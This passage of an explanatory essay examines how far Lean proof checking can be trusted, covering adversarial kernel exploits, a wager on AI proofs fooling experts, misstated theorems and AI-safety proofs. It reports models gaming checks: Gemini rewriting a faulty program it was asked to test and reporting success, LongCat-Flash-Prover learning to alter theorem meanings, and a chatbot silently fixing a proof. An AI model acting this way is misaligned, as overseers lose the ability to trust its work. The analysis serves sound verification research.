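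The bound applies only to future proofs of the same kind as the past ones, which excludes an adversary's. The kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof was present throughout years of ordinary use, and no honest mistake is known to have got past the kernel because of it. Yet Kumar's code passes every time on the same versions of Lean. A billion more honest mistakes would not have changed that, because the elaborator stops them before they reach the kernel.

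To bound the risk from an author that searches for kernel bugs, each trial must itself be such a search. If ten independent searches of equal strength had all found nothing, the exact formula would still allow a 26% chance that the next one succeeds. Nobody has published results from anything close to ten such searches on the repaired kernel, and the next search may use a stronger model. These limits are the best argument for a correctness theorem like con-leche's, which holds for every input regardless of who chose it.

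### The $256 wager

In September 2026 two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof would fool Lean's experts. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity. One of them, a researcher with a background in computer security, wins if all of the following happens within a year:

1. Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
2. At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on the Lean users' forum.
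3. It nevertheless takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it misstates the theorem in a subtle way or because it exploits a bug or vulnerability in Lean.

The researcher expects companies to spend heavily on training models to use Lean, and expects those models to learn to cheat. Attackers also often exploit effects that a system's designers did not account for. Rowhammer, for example, changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and a similar attack might corrupt a kernel while the displayed proof looks harmless.

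The other bettor, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but is betting that they will be detected. Code that changes how Lean reads a file has to use a few distinctive commands, which an investigator can search for. The exported proof is inert text, so people can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it with any number of tools without running the author's code. An exploit that gets past the kernels would have to look normal in all of those tools. The metaprogrammer is less confident about detecting a small exploit in an enormous proof, because models can now write 100 million lines, and admits having given little thought to misstated theorems.

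No proof that meets the terms seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the bet runs until September 2027. Alpöge's proof, which AI helped write, is the closest thing to a test so far. Far more than two experts examined it for far more than 48 hours and found no flaw.

A win for the metaprogrammer would not show that all such flaws come to light, because a flaw that nobody discovers before the deadline also counts as a win. The researcher could win because of a misstated theorem, which would not be evidence against any kernel.

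### When the theorem is the wrong one

In the formula, e is far below s because checkers reject invalid proofs. Now let "wrong" mean that a valid proof establishes a different statement from the one its reader has in mind. A kernel passes such a proof as readily as any other, so e equals s, and the formula reduces to

πs / (πs + (1 − π)s) = π

Checking proofs doesn't change the share of wrong statements, whether one kernel checks them or thirty-six do. Only comparing each statement with a trusted one, or having a person read the definitions, can reduce that share.

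A finished proof can be evidence that the formal statement is correct when a mistake in the definitions would probably make the theorem false. Buzzard makes this argument about the classification of finite simple groups.

Even careful people often make errors of this sort. The website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's four questions to its own articles and the 26 Lean files published to support them. Its report, *The Footprint Moved*, found that six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements in the articles claimed more than the files proved. OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 show the same gap on a larger scale. One announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Formal proof has clearly had some value here too,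 since a sign error has forced the retraction of three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code.

A checked theorem may also come with a written argument that nobody has checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot the correct claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put that proof into Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result, so the user got no warning that the original proof was wrong.

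Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorems need five. The main theorem is proved either way, but a mathematician who uses the paper's sharper bound cannot cite the Lean proof for it. They also show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it is of little use for judging how hard a particular paper is to translate. Torres notes that the Riemann proof avoids the difficulty because it has no written version from which the code could differ.

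In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow said that a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture is considerably easier to deal with than a claim that Lean has validated some lemma in a preprint, because an average referee can't easily tell whether the formal version of the lemma means the same thing as the original, even if the author is cooperative. But famous conjectures can also have long formal statements. According to the Xena post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

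### Claims about software and AI systems

Software usually has no counterpart to Mathlib's vetted line about the zeta function. Somebody has to write a specification for each program, and it must describe things outside mathematics, such as a processor, a network or potential attackers. Chow gave the example of a state that wants others to adopt a strange new cryptographic design and offers a proof that it is secure. The proof has to define what an attacker can do, and the state could leave out its own method of attack. Every kernel would still correctly accept the theorem.

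Buzzard's exception seldom applies to program verification, where a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification includes enough requirements. A mistake in the definition of a finite group tends to make a theorem false, but omitting a requirement from a specification makes the program easier to verify. IronFleet's servers still passed verification after researchers disabled the code that recognises repeated requests.

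An AI that writes the program, the specification and the proof can change whichever part is most convenient. In one trial, an early version of Google's Gemini was given a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked to test it. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. A model could likewise prove a theorem about its own version of a program rather than the one people run.

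Some proposals for making AI safe rely on proofs about what an AI system can do. Suppose a company proves that a filter never lets an AI agent delete files outside one folder. People can understand and test that statement, and the proof would be useful, but it wouldn't cover an agent that overwrites the files or persuades an employee to delete them. A broader claim, such as that a model will never deceive its users, has no agreed formal definition, so there is not yet a theorem for a kernel to check.

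The easiest way to cheat is usually to change what the theorem means. LongCat-Flash-Prover learned to do this during training, without exploiting a kernel bug. An author who supplies the definitions as well as the proof can get a worthless theorem past a kernel with no bugs. If the statement is instead fixed in someone else's challenge file, the author has to defeat the checkers to cheat.
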